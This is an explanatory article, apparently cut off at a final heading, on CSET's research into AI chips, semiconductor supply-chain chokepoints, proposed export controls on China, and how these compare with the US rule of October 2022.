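# CSET's semiconductor research: AI chips, supply-chain chokepoints and export controls

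## Why CSET treated chips as the key to AI, 2019–2020

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a policy research group at Georgetown University. Since 2019 its researchers have studied computer chips as a way for governments to influence how artificial intelligence (AI) develops. Saif Khan, Alexander Mann, Will Hunt and colleagues argued that the most advanced AI needs the most advanced chips, and that the United States and a few allied democracies control the means of making them. Export controls, they argued, could therefore keep China dependent on imports. In October 2022 the US government restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them, though whether such controls work is still disputed.

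CSET opened in early 2019 in Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had run IARPA, the research organisation of the US intelligence community. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, recommended $55 million over five years to launch CSET, as part of its work on potential risks from advanced AI. Georgetown University said the grant made CSET the largest US centre devoted to AI and policy. From early on, CSET described AI as resting on a "triad" of computing power, algorithms and data, and its chip research is about computing power.

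### Transistors, nodes and fabs

A chip is a small piece of semiconductor material, usually silicon, that carries electronic circuits. The circuits consist of transistors, tiny switches that are either on (1) or off (0). An advanced chip has billions of them. Factories called fabs print many chips at a time on a silicon disc called a wafer, then cut the wafer up.

The industry sorts chip manufacturing into generations, called nodes, and names each by a length in nanometres (nm). Each new node has a smaller number and fits roughly twice as many transistors in a given area. In 2020 the newest node was 5 nm. Smaller transistors also switch faster and use less energy, so a chip from a newer node does more work per second and per unit of electricity. From the 1960s to the 2010s, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law.

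### The argument of *AI Chips*

Khan and Mann set out the case for chips in CSET's *AI Chips* (April 2020). The US government was then considering how to control the spread of AI technology, and they judged general-purpose AI software, datasets and algorithms to be poor targets. In *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2021), Khan later listed what makes an item a good target: it is a physical thing that is hard to steal or copy, it is expensive, making it takes know-how that people cannot easily write down, and it has few suppliers. Advanced chips meet all these criteria, while an algorithm in a published paper falls far short because anyone can read it and send a copy abroad for free.

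That makes chips controllable. Whether controlling them would matter depends on how badly AI developers need the best chips, and most of *AI Chips* is about that need.

For decades, designing a chip for one kind of task was usually a bad investment. Makers of central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers, could spread their design costs over enormous sales. CPUs also improved so quickly under Moore's law that a specialised rival soon lost its advantage. Khan and Mann argued that two changes had made specialised chips a better investment. Demand for AI had created a large market for them, and Moore's law was slowing, because shrinking transistors further had become extremely difficult and expensive. When CPUs improve slowly, a specialised design keeps its advantage for longer. *The total cost of a TSMC 5nm chip exceeds 2,900 yuan?* (2020), an article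 on the Chinese technology site 雷锋网 (Leifeng), reproduced some of their figures, which showed the cost of chipmaking equipment rising 11% a year and design costs per chip 24%, while the chip market grew 7%. Only three companies (TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States) were still competing at the most advanced nodes.

The advantage itself comes from the arithmetic of neural networks, the type of program behind most recent AI. A neural network spends most of its running time multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. These calculations are identical, predictable and independent of one another, and AI chips exploit this in four ways:

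- **Parallel calculation.** No multiplication has to wait for the result of another, so the chip performs a great many at once. A CPU works largely in sequence.
- **Low precision.** Neural networks tolerate rounding. A chip that handles shorter numbers needs fewer transistors for each calculation.
- **Faster memory access.** Fetching numbers from a separate memory chip takes time and energy. Some designs avoid this by storing an entire AI algorithm on the chip.
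- **Dedicated programming languages.** These translate AI code efficiently into instructions for the particular chip.

Khan and Mann counted three types of processor as AI chips. Graphics processing units (GPUs), first built to draw images, run many kinds of parallel calculation, and developers mostly used them for training, the stage in which a network learns from data. Field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs) have circuits that the customer can reconfigure after manufacture, and developers mostly used them for inference, running a trained network on new inputs. Application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs) have a fixed design for a narrow task and can serve either purpose. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* gives Google's Tensor Processing Units as an example. Khan and Mann's argument about design has held up. The Stanford computer scientist John Hennessy made much the same case six years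 later in his lecture slides, *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* (2026). He showed that the time between nodes was still growing, and credited the success of specialised designs to more efficient parallelism and less circuitry devoted to control.

Khan and Mann wrote that an AI chip a thousand times as efficient as a CPU offers a gain equal to 26 years of CPU improvement. This is consistent with figures 雷锋网 reproduced, which show CPU efficiency doubling every 2.6 years since 2000. At that rate, a thousandfold gain, or about ten doublings (2¹⁰ = 1,024), takes 26 years.

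Both assumptions behind this estimate make it larger. The first is the rate of CPU progress. Before 2000, CPU efficiency doubled every 1.57 years, and at that rate a thousandfold gain would have taken under 16 years. The second is the thousandfold gain itself, which is the top of the range. *Why AI Chips Matter* (Khan 2020), a short version of the argument for policymakers, puts the cost advantage of specialised chips in training at 10 to 1,000 times. At the slower rate of CPU progress used in the estimate, a tenfold gain equals only about nine years, though that is still a long lag.

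### What an older chip costs

CSET argued that AI chips must be made at a recent node as well as being specialised. The node requirement matters more for policy, because controls on chipmaking equipment work by keeping a country's fabs at older nodes. Khan defined "state-of-the-art" broadly, as 16 nm or better, which included technology up to five years old. He estimated that such chips were at least ten times as cost-effective as older ones over a typical three-year working life.

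That estimate comes from a cost model. Khan and Mann started from Nvidia's P100, a 16 nm GPU with 15.3 billion transistors on 610 square millimetres of silicon. They then imagined a 5 nm chip of the same size, which would hold 90.7 billion transistors, and calculated what equivalent computing hardware would cost at each older node. They estimated that TSMC charged about $17,000 for a 5 nm wafer. A wafer yields about 71 chips of this size, so each costs $238 to manufacture. Design adds $108 and packaging and testing add $80, for a total of $426.

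The purchase price differs little between recent nodes. A 16 nm wafer cost only about $4,000, or $56 per chip, but it takes nearly six such chips to match the transistor count of one 5 nm chip, which brings the price to $331. The equivalent price at 7 nm was $233, slightly less than at 5 nm. Using older chips raises the electricity bill more than the purchase price, because their bigger transistors need more energy for every calculation, and energy makes up most of the total cost of old chips.

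Khan later used the model to compare possible export controls. If controls deny a country every node from a given threshold downwards, its fabs are left with the chips just outside that threshold. Against 5 nm chips, those cost:

| Controls start at | Cost of the best chips left, relative to 5 nm |
| --- | --- |
| 45 nm | 25 times |
| 28 nm | 13 times |
| 16 nm | 5 times |
| 5 nm | less than 2 times |

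Scotten Jones, whose company sells competing cost models, objected to Khan and Mann's inputs in *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices* (2020). He noted that they had applied TSMC's average cost ratios to every node, though profit margins and other costs vary from node to node. They had also written off equipment at about 25% a year, while TSMC writes it off in equal parts over five years, so its 90 nm equipment had no book value left by 2020. He concluded that the estimated wafer prices were too low at 90 nm and too high at 5 nm, though not wrong by an order of magnitude. These corrections would strengthen the case for new chips, since they make old wafers more expensive and new ones cheaper. Khan and Mann's 5 nm price of about $17,000 also looks reasonable in hindsight, because the research group Epoch AI gives the same figure for a wafer from 4NP, TSMC's later refinement of that generation.

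A more serious limitation is that the model values chips at their production cost, while buyers pay much more. AI chips now sell for tens of thousands of dollars each, and one draws around 1,000 watts at full load, according to Epoch AI. Over three years, it would use about 26,000 kilowatt-hours, which at eight cents each is roughly $2,000, a small part of the total cost. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* also found that hardware and construction account for nearly all of the difference in data-centre costs between China and America, and electricity for very little. The ratios in the table therefore probably fit a country that makes its own older chips at cost better than a company that buys chips at market prices.

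By Khan's own figures, the node contributes a factor of at least 10 to the advantage and specialisation a factor of 10 to 1,000, for a combined 100 to 10,000. Denser transistors also cannot explain most of the gain in later hardware. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 delivers roughly 200 times the performance of the P100 at 5.5 times the price, but density rose only about sixfold between 16 nm and 5 nm. Larger chips and better designs account for much of the difference. A country stuck at an older node can still improve its designs, so holding back its fabs takes away only part of the benefit.

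### Is computing power the main constraint?

Khan and Mann concluded that it was "virtually impossible" to develop and deploy cutting-edge AI without state-of-the-art chips. In support, Khan cited an estimate that the computation used to train leading systems had doubled every few months since 2012. The best systems from Google's DeepMind cost between $5 million and $100 million to train, and computing made up nearly 30% of OpenAI's costs in 2017.

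Two later CSET studies complicated this picture. In *AI and Compute* (2022), Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser concluded that training computation could not keep growing at the same pace for long. They cited cost, the supply of chips and the engineering difficulty of spreading one model over many processors, and expected progress to depend more on better algorithms. For *The Main Resource Is the Human* (2023), Musser and colleagues surveyed more than 400 AI researchers, who tended to say that their projects depended more on talent than on computing power. The survey is good evidence about the field as a whole, but weaker evidence about the handful of companies that train the largest models, which are the main concern of chip controls.

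A harder test came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American systems on many reasoning tests. DeepSeek had reported that the final training run of the underlying model, V3, used about 2,000 Nvidia chips and cost less than $6 million, excluding earlier experiments, staff and the purchase of hardware. Many commentators concluded that clever engineering can substitute for chips. On that view, export controls do little to hold back a capable laboratory and may even lead it to use chips more efficiently.

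In 2025, Adamson, Khan and colleagues granted in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China* that DeepSeek had matched its US competitors in efficiency. They also granted that China had more doctoral graduates in science and engineering, several times the electricity generating capacity of the United States, and equal access to public internet data. The main remaining American advantage was access to large quantities of advanced chips. Efficiency gains multiply what a company can do with its hardware, so if two companies are equally efficient, the one with ten times the chips can still train larger models and serve more users.

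The reply seems right, but it assumes that more computing power will keep improving AI, and the DeepSeek case does not settle whether it will. The case is also weak evidence about older nodes, because DeepSeek trained V3 on modern Nvidia chips that Nvidia had limited to comply with US export rules. It showed that a good laboratory can manage with fewer advanced chips than people had assumed, but not that it can manage without them.

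AI companies' spending and demand for chips in 2026 suggest that they still expect returns from more computing power. According to Epoch AI, chips and computing time make up 54–62% of spending at leading AI companies, about twice the share that Khan reported for OpenAI in 2017. In May 2026 the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) wrote that chip manufacturing was becoming the binding constraint on building AI data centres, and that American companies could not buy as many chips as they wanted. Epoch AI found that demand still exceeded supply in November, although total computing capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year.

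*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) had instead projected that chipmakers could probably supply the largest AI supercomputers of 2030, and that electric power would be the harder limit. The power needs of leading systems were doubling every year, and the biggest, xAI's Colossus, already drew about 300 megawatts for its 200,000 chips. Both findings can be true, because a single giant installation may run short of power while the industry as a whole runs short of chips. Power may yet become the tighter limit in the United States, but chips are more likely to remain the scarce input in China, which has much more generating capacity. Khan and Mann's argument depends on the Chinese case.

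## The map of chokepoints and the proposed controls, 2019–2021

China could escape its dependence on foreign chips by making advanced chips itself. CSET's researchers therefore looked at what Chinese fabs had to buy abroad, and from whom. Khan (2019) gave a first answer in a short brief, *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, which singled out photolithography machines. In January 2021, Khan, Mann and Peterson (2021) published the full survey, *The Semiconductor Supply Chain*, which examined the industry step by step.

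CSET's researchers used the word "chokepoint" for an input that advanced chip production needs and that only the United States and its allies produce. In his 2019 brief, Khan connected this idea to two theories from international relations. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman had described "weaponized interdependence," in which a state can cut off a rival because it has authority over a central point in an international network. Companies build these networks for efficiency, and the networks come to run through a few such points. Allan Dafoe and Jeffrey Ding had argued that a country is strategically dependent on a good that has few foreign suppliers and that buyers still need when its price rises.

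### Who leads each step

Making a chip often takes more than 1,000 steps, and the work can cross national borders 70 times or more. The process begins with research, on which US companies spent $39.8 billion in 2019 and Chinese companies spent $2.6 billion in 2018.

Engineers then design the chip, deciding what it should do, drawing up its circuits and turning them into a physical layout. With billions of transistors to place, they depend on electronic design automation (EDA) software. They also license ready-made blocks of circuitry, known as core IP, from companies such as Britain's Arm. Some companies, such as Nvidia, only design chips and pay a foundry (a fab that works for outside customers) to make them. The fab needs wafers, chemicals and dozens of kinds of machine. Finally, a packaging plant cuts up the wafer, tests the chips and encloses each one in a protective case.

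Khan and colleagues estimated how much each step contributes to the value of the world's chips, and which countries' companies led it in 2019:

| Step or input | Share of value | Leaders' market shares | China's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip design | 29.8% | United States 47%, South Korea 19% | 5% |
| EDA software | 1.5% | United States 96% | under 1% |
| Core IP | 0.9% | United States 52%, Europe 43% | 2% |
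| Wafers | 2.5% | Japan 56%, Taiwan 16% | 4% |
| Fab equipment | 14.9% | United States 44%, Japan 29%, Europe 23% | 1% |
| Fabrication | 38.4% | United States 33%, South Korea 22%, Taiwan 19% | 7% |
| Packaging equipment | 2.4% | Japan 44%, United States 23% | 9% |
| Packaging and testing | 9.6% | Taiwan 29%, United States 28% | 14% |

Overall, US companies contributed 39% of the value, companies from allied countries and Taiwan 53%, and Chinese companies 6%.

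An input's share of value is a poor guide to the leverage it offers. Electronic design automation (EDA) software accounts for only 1.5% of the value, but nobody can design an advanced chip without American EDA programs. China's EDA companies employed about 300 engineers, against more than 5,000 at Synopsys, one of the American leaders.

The fabrication row is also misleading because it counts old and new chips together. SMIC, China's most advanced chipmaker, had reached 14 nm but could process only 6,000 wafers a month at that node, or 0.2% of world capacity for processors at 16 nm or better. China was strongest in packaging and in raw materials, including about 96% of the world's low-grade gallium.

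### Photolithography

A fab builds a chip in layers, sometimes dozens of them, and repeats roughly the same cycle for each:

1. A deposition tool covers the wafer with a thin film of material.
2. Another tool coats the film with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light.
3. A photolithography machine shines light through a photomask, a transparent plate that carries the circuit pattern. The light makes parts of the photoresist dissolve, which leaves the pattern on the wafer.
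4. An etching tool carves the pattern into the film underneath.
5. Other tools remove the leftover photoresist and flatten the surface for the next layer.

The third step limits how small the transistors can be, and light with a shorter wavelength can print finer patterns. Argon fluoride (ArF) machines use light of 193 nm. ArF immersion machines add a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image, and chipmakers have used them for nodes from 45 nm down to 7 nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nm, and mass production at 5 nm requires them. ASML of the Netherlands and Japan's Nikon both sell ArF immersion machines, but only ASML sells EUV machines.

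Electron beams can draw patterns just as fine without a photomask, but they draw each pattern bit by bit, which is far too slow for mass production. The industry mostly uses them to make photomasks. Photolithography machines copy a whole pattern at once, but they are extremely hard to build. An EUV machine has about 100,000 parts and costs over $100 million. Khan and colleagues therefore ranked EUV and ArF immersion machines as China's top chokepoint.

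In 2019 the Dutch government declined to renew ASML's licence to ship EUV machines to China, but controlling EUV alone would leave a large gap. TSMC first produced 7 nm chips with ArF immersion machines, and a Chinese fab that could still buy those machines might eventually do the same.

Lithography has remained a stronger chokepoint than some of the others. CSET reported in 2025 that Dutch companies had 79% of the lithography market and Japanese companies 17%, and that China's share had barely grown since 2019. In etching and cleaning tools, China's share had risen from under 3% to almost 9%.

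### From the first brief to a proposal

In 2019 Khan estimated that without foreign equipment China's fabs would eventually fall back to 90 nm at best, but he said controls would have "complex positive and negative effects" and left those effects for later study.

Four months later, in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, Khan and Flynn (2020) urged the United States, Japan and the Netherlands to deny China photolithography machines capable of 45 nm or better, along with other equipment that only those countries and their allies could supply. They argued that if China had to keep importing its best chips, democracies could decide which Chinese buyers received them and withhold them from the military and surveillance agencies.

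They calculated that the controls would reduce Chinese companies' share of world fab capacity from 15.2% to 10.6% measured in wafers, and from 3% to 0.2% measured in transistors, which gives more weight to advanced fabs. They assumed for both estimates that China would eventually lose all its capacity at 45 nm and below, because its imported machines would wear out and it could not maintain them without foreign help.

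That assumption makes the estimate closer to an upper limit than a forecast. Khan and Flynn's main precedent was Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese chipmaker that came under US export controls in 2018. American and Dutch equipment companies withdrew their support staff, and Fujian Jinhua halted operations. But it was still installing machines in a new $6 billion fab. An established chipmaker with trained staff and working production lines would probably last much longer.

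### The plan as a series of decisions

Khan turned the proposal into a decision procedure in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*. The procedure has eight numbered options, some with variants, and three goals. Governments would first try to slow China's construction of fabs. If that failed, they would try to slow its progress in chip design. Once either effort had kept China dependent on imports, they would control which Chinese buyers could get advanced chips.

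The order matters because restricting chips first would give China a stronger reason to make its own. After the United States stopped China's national supercomputing centres from buying Intel processors, the centres bought Chinese-designed ones. Khan and Flynn had also argued that controls on chips might be unwise until controls on equipment had limited what Chinese fabs could produce.

For the first goal, Khan set out three ways to control equipment. Option 1A covers lithography alone. It is precise because each kind of lithography machine suits a particular range of nodes. A fab that cannot get the right machine has no reason to buy the rest of the production line. But the United States makes none of the key machines, so it would depend on the Dutch and Japanese governments. Without Dutch cooperation, the United States and Japan could fall back on option 1B, which covers other equipment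 such as advanced etching and inspection tools. Some of these tools work at many nodes, so officials would have to judge each sale by the fab buying the tool. China was also closer to making such tools itself.

Option 1C combines the two. Under it, American companies would lose sales too, which would make it easier to ask the Dutch and Japanese to give up theirs. It would also force China to replace many kinds of machines at once, instead of concentrating its subsidies on lithography.

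Two further options serve the same goal. Option 2 adds controls on photomasks, the tools for making them, and photoresists. Fabs use up photoresist as they make chips, so controlling it would affect existing fabs quickly. Japan's 2019 limits on photoresists and other chemicals soon endangered Samsung's production, but the pressure faded as South Korean companies began developing replacements and finding other suppliers. Option 3 concerns EDA software. Each fab gives software companies a "process design kit", a model of its manufacturing process, so that their programs can produce designs the fab can make. If American companies stopped accepting these kits from advanced Chinese fabs, nobody could design chips for those fabs. Khan conceded that export law might not cover this exchange, because the information goes from the Chinese fab to the American company.

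The fallback options deal with chip design. Governments could deny Chinese designers EDA software (4A) and core IP or processor designs (4B), or keep leading fabs' process design kits from Chinese software companies (5). Khan ranked all three below the controls on fabs. Options 4A and 4B could cost American and British companies revenue, and Chinese designers could pirate the software.

For the third goal, the countries with advanced fabs could control chip exports directly (6A). The United States could also use its foreign direct product rule, which extends export controls to goods made abroad with US technology (6B). It had already used a version of this rule against the Chinese company Huawei in 2020, and TSMC complied. Alternatively, it could use a rule based on the share of American content in a product, amended to count chip designs (6C). If China had good fabs but weak designers, governments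 would also need to control exports of chip designs (7). Option 8 would make cloud companies check who was buying large amounts of computing power, because a Chinese customer can rent chips that it is not allowed to import.

### Where to draw the line

Most of these controls need a node threshold, and Khan compared four. The spending column shows how much he expected fabs in China to spend in 2021 on equipment that each threshold would cover.

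| Controls start at | Equipment that fabs need from this node on | Spending affected | Expected effectiveness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45 nm | Mainly ArF immersion machines | $9.6 billion | Moderate in the near term, as China already has substantial capacity |
| 28 nm | ArF immersion machines and tools for new transistor materials | $7.5 billion | High in at least the near term |
| 16 nm | Tools for three-dimensional transistors | $1.1 billion | High in the medium or long term |
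| 5 nm | EUV machines | None | High in the long term, but perhaps too narrow to matter |

The main choice was between starting the controls at 28 nm and starting them at 16 nm, either of which Khan thought would be effective for longer than starting at 45 nm. According to CSET's cost model, starting at 28 nm instead of 16 nm would make China's best remaining chips about 2.6 times as expensive, but it would put nearly seven times as much equipment revenue at risk.

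The thresholds also differ in how long they might hold. China was already trying to build its own 28 nm equipment but had no comparable effort at 16 nm. A 28 nm rule would do more harm at first, but it would also strengthen China's incentive to continue that work. For AI alone, 16 nm looks like the better choice, since developers rarely use chips from older nodes. The case for 28 nm is that it leaves a wider margin if Chinese fabs manage to improve on the machines they have.

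### Conditions

Khan's plan depends on several conditions. One is that governments should refuse licences to Chinese fabs by default, a policy known as presumption of denial. The United States already required licences for some chipmaking equipment, but officials judged applications case by case and usually approved them. When the United States restricted sales to SMIC in December 2020, it applied presumption of denial only to equipment "uniquely required" for chips at 10 nm or better. Nearly all American equipment used for those chips can also be used to make 14 nm chips, so the stricter policy covered very little.

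Khan also argued that the controls should be plurilateral, meaning that all the main supplier countries apply them together. When the United States earlier restricted satellite exports on its own, foreign companies began serving the customers American companies lost. The existing forum for such agreements, the Wassenaar Arrangement, had 42 members, including Russia, so Khan proposed a smaller group of chip-producing countries. He advised against controlling anything China could already make.

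Companies from the United States, Taiwan and South Korea own advanced fabs in China. Khan proposed letting them keep importing equipment for existing fabs if they obeyed the controls on chips, but restricting supplies to new ones. This exemption would protect allied companies but make the controls considerably less effective. By Khan and Flynn's figures, fabs in China made up 6.1% of world capacity measured in transistors. Controls starting at 45 nm that spared the foreign-owned fabs would reduce this only to 3.3%.

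Khan argued that chip exports to China for peaceful commercial use should continue. Private Chinese buyers spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips, far more than the $15 billion a year China spent subsidising its own chip industry. Khan warned that losing that revenue could do irreparable harm to American chipmakers. He proposed denying chips only to the Chinese state, supercomputing centres, human-rights violators and companies working with the military.

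This may be the hardest condition to enforce. Khan noted that the US Defense Department uses less than 1% of the world's chips and that China's military probably uses little more. A ban on military sales would therefore cost chipmakers almost nothing, but a small leak from the very large civilian trade could supply the military's needs. As a partial solution, Khan proposed requiring exporters to report who bought AI chips and how many, so that governments could tighten the rules if they found misuse.

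### Paying for the controls

To win over equipment companies and allied governments, Khan proposed that public research funding replace the companies' lost gross margin. Gross margin is revenue minus the cost of making the goods. It is the right measure because a company that loses the sale of a machine also avoids the cost of building it. His estimate for a ban covering all fabs in China runs as follows:

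- Fabs in China would spend $13.2 billion on equipment in 2021, and 94% of it, about $12.4 billion, would go to American, Japanese and Dutch companies.
- At a gross margin of 45%, those sales are worth $5.6 billion a year.
- Over two years, the loss is $11.2 billion.

Controls starting at 28 nm would affect 56.4% of the spending and cause a loss of $6.3 billion, while controls starting at 16 nm would affect 8.2% and cause a loss of about $920 million.

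The two-year limit rests on an argument about demand. The world needs the same number of chips wherever they are made, so if China builds fewer fabs, other countries will build more and buy the equipment China would have bought. A new fab takes about three years to build, and Khan subtracted one year to allow for existing order backlogs, advance notice of the controls and deliveries made before construction ends.

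This is reasonable as long as the equipment companies lose only their sales to Chinese fabs. If Chinese suppliers take over those sales and use the income to compete elsewhere, the losses will continue after the compensation stops. The companies would also find it hard to increase their research spending by the full amount of the compensation. At the 28 nm threshold, they would receive about $3.2 billion a year for research, a third of the $9.4 billion the industry was already spending. Khan expected that they might have to replace some of their own research spending with public money.

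He also wanted the United States to subsidise new domestic fabs. Its share of world fab capacity had dropped by two-thirds since 1990, to 10%, and it had no foundry more advanced than 12 nm. Congress had just authorised grants, using provisions from the CHIPS for America Act, but had not yet funded them. CSET later argued that these incentives could reverse the decline if the government targeted them carefully.

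Khan acknowledged other risks that money would not remove. Companies might move abroad to escape the rules, and RISC-V, a consortium that develops open chip designs, was already leaving the United States for Switzerland. China might also retaliate by penalising foreign companies or restricting raw materials; it supplied 80% of American rare-earth imports and half of gallium imports. To lower this risk, he advised governments to use controls only for security and human rights, not for purely economic aims. Beijing had little reason to accept the distinction, because under the same plan chip production was to move from China to the United States and its allies.

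### Could China build its own equipment?

All of this would fail if China learned to make the machines itself. Hunt, Khan and Peterson examined that possibility in *China's Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (March 2021), and CSET's summary lists five "accelerants" that could help China catch up:

- specialised components, such as light sources and optics, which equipment companies often buy from suppliers
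- government subsidies
- explicit knowledge, gained by taking machines apart or stealing designs
- practical know-how, carried by experienced engineers
- cooperation with fabs, which test new machines and help to improve them

They recommended controlling components and technical data as well as finished machines, and screening Chinese investment in equipment companies.

The recommendations on practical know-how were more restrained. About 1,100 Chinese nationals worked for equipment companies outside China, and few of them returned to China. US law treats showing controlled data to a foreign employee as a "deemed export" that may need a licence, and in 2019 licences for Chinese nationals took almost seven weeks on average. Hunt and his co-authors wanted more exemptions and faster decisions, because strict rules could send home engineers whose knowledge China lacked. In earlier work that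 Khan cited, Hunt and Remco Zwetsloot had found that immigrants made up about 90,000 of the 220,000 workers with graduate technical degrees in semiconductors and related industries. Their policy options included more work visas and an end to per-country limits on green cards.

Equipment controls are most likely to speed up Chinese toolmakers' progress by strengthening their cooperation with fabs. The toolmakers had struggled to find fabs willing to test unproven machines while better foreign ones were on sale. Controls take the foreign machines away, and CSET concluded in 2025 that this had given Chinese fabs more reason to buy from domestic suppliers and develop tools with them.

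## From the reports to the export controls of October 2022

Several of the people behind these proposals soon had the chance to carry them out. By 2021 Jason Matheny, Saif Khan, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan had moved from CSET to the Biden administration, where CSET alumni took posts in the National Security Council and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The main account of what followed is The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials. Many spoke anonymously and some were describing their own work, so the account is more reliable on the order of events than on who deserves credit.

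The idea also came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to study how AI could strengthen national security. Matheny was one of its commissioners. In its 2021 final report, the commission recommended that the United States and its allies coordinate controls on chipmaking equipment. *The United States Announces Export Controls* (2023), a legal note in the *American Journal of International Law*, quotes the commission's warning that a rival with better chips "could gain the upper hand in every domain of warfare." Chris McGuire, who led research at the commission, also joined the administration.

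Even before Biden took office, the new officials had been told to start on equipment controls. With support from Jake Sullivan, the national security advisor, they extended the plan to AI chips and to goods that foreign companies make with American technology. Chhabra got the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments to agree. A former Commerce official told The Wire China that the team took existing law and "stretched the rubber band as far as it could go." Biden asked for narrow controls ("use a scalpel") and approved them by early 2022.

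Nvidia was then about to begin full production of the H100, its most powerful chip, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. When Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China responded with missile launches and large military exercises. One former official said this created an "enabling environment" for controls that were already well advanced. That month the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its best AI chips to China.

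### What the Chinese military was buying

Khan's plan had left open the problem of how to sell chips to Chinese companies without supplying the military. In June 2022, CSET published evidence on this problem in *Silicon Twist*, which examined 66,000 purchase records that Chinese military units and state-owned defence companies had published in 2020. The records included 24 contracts for a total of 97 AI chips. American companies, mainly Nvidia, Xilinx, Intel and Microsemi, had designed nearly all of these chips. *Silicon Twist* found no public orders for high-end AI chips of Chinese design.

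Ninety-seven chips is a small number; DeepSeek later used about 2,000 to train one model. Public records also leave out secret purchases, so the study is weak evidence of how much computing power the military had. It is better evidence of how the military got its chips. Military buyers often ordered finished AI systems from universities and private companies, which could buy American chips themselves. Export rules aimed at military customers do not easily prevent such purchases.

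CSET thought controls on particular buyers were not enough, but it also opposed an embargo on chip exports to China because it would alienate allies and endanger the American chip industry. It suggested basing controls on a chip's technical features, whoever the buyer was, and thought this would work only with allied support. The researchers added that too many unknowns remained to settle the question with confidence.

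### The rule of 7 October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, issued the new rule on 7 October. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) justifies the controls by citing China's use of advanced computing for nuclear weapons design, hypersonic missiles, military decision-making and surveillance of its citizens.

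Under the controls, the seller of an AI chip needs a licence only if the chip reaches two thresholds. Kendler (2022), in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, gave them as 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and a connection to other chips that carries 600 gigabytes per second. *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, by Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), explains why the controls include connection speed. Data centres that train large models link many chips together, while a powerful chip in a games console works mostly alone, so China could keep buying console chips.

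A separate control covers supercomputers in China that can perform 100 petaflops (100 million billion calculations per second) on 64-bit numbers, or 200 petaflops on 32-bit numbers, within a volume of 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). Exporters need a licence for specified items that they know will go into such a machine or help to maintain it. Kendler described these machines as "exascale", although 100 petaflops is a tenth of an exaflop.

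For fabs in China, the thresholds depend on what the fab makes:

- logic chips, which do the calculating, at 16 or 14 nm or below, with three-dimensional transistors
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, at 18 nm or below
- NAND, which stores data long-term, with 128 layers or more

Any American tool or component, even an old or ordinary one, needs a licence if it is going to a fab above these levels. Allen concluded that the government was trying to put SMIC's 14 nm production line out of business. Some advanced tools that only American companies make also need a licence for export to any buyer in China, as do items for developing or producing chipmaking equipment there.

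The rule also limits what Americans may do. The export control law of 2018 lets the government regulate activities of "US persons" that relate to nuclear weapons, missiles and a few other matters. BIS argued that advanced chips could contribute to such weapons, and that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between civilian and military research, made it hard to tell which chips would. American citizens, permanent residents and companies, and anyone inside the United States, therefore need a licence to ship or service equipment for an advanced Chinese fab, even if the equipment falls outside US export law. According to *The United States Announces Export Controls*, many American executives and engineers in China's chip industry resigned, lost their jobs or moved to other work.

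Three versions of the foreign direct product rule extend the controls abroad: one for advanced chips, one for supercomputers and one for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist. Because fabs everywhere use American machines, TSMC cannot make a controlled chip for a Chinese customer without a US licence. A Chinese company that designs such a chip with American software also needs a US licence to send the design to a fab abroad.

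BIS reviews most applications under a presumption of denial. It reviews applications for fabs in China with American or allied owners case by case, considering their technology, customers and compliance plans. BIS also issued a temporary licence, valid until April 2023, so that companies could keep assembling and testing chips in China for customers elsewhere. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix received one-year permissions for their Chinese operations.

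### How it compared with CSET's plan

| | Khan's plan, 2021 | Rule of October 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equipment | Lithography and other tools | American tools, and components for Chinese toolmakers |
| Threshold for logic chips | 28 nm or 16 nm preferred | 16 or 14 nm |
| Licences for Chinese fabs | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Allied-owned fabs in China | Continued supply to existing fabs, on conditions | Case-by-case review |
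| Allies | Act together | United States acts first |
| AI chips for civilian buyers | Keep selling, but report who buys | Presumption of denial above the thresholds |
| Cloud computing | Check large customers | No control |

The controls resemble CSET's recommendations most closely on manufacturing. The restriction on components follows advice from Hunt, Khan and Peterson, as does BIS's decision to exempt deemed exports from the new China-specific licence requirements. The exemption meant that American companies did not need extra licences to let Chinese employees work with the newly controlled technology.

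The United States, however, could at first carry out only part of the plan for equipment, because it makes none of the key lithography machines. Its unilateral controls were close to Khan's fallback option of controlling other tools, but lacked the Japanese participation he had assumed.

The rule departed further from Khan's proposals in its treatment of chips. Khan had wanted to limit China's fabs first and keep selling chips for peaceful commercial use, but the administration restricted fabs and chips at the same time. BIS expected the new chip controls to produce 1,600 additional licence applications a year and the rest of the rule to produce fewer than 100.

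The rule did not restrict cloud access to the chips, and CSIS pointed out that Chinese-owned data centres outside China could still buy them. A company with dozens of such centres could order 10% more chips than it needed and smuggle the surplus into China.

### Why dependence was no longer enough

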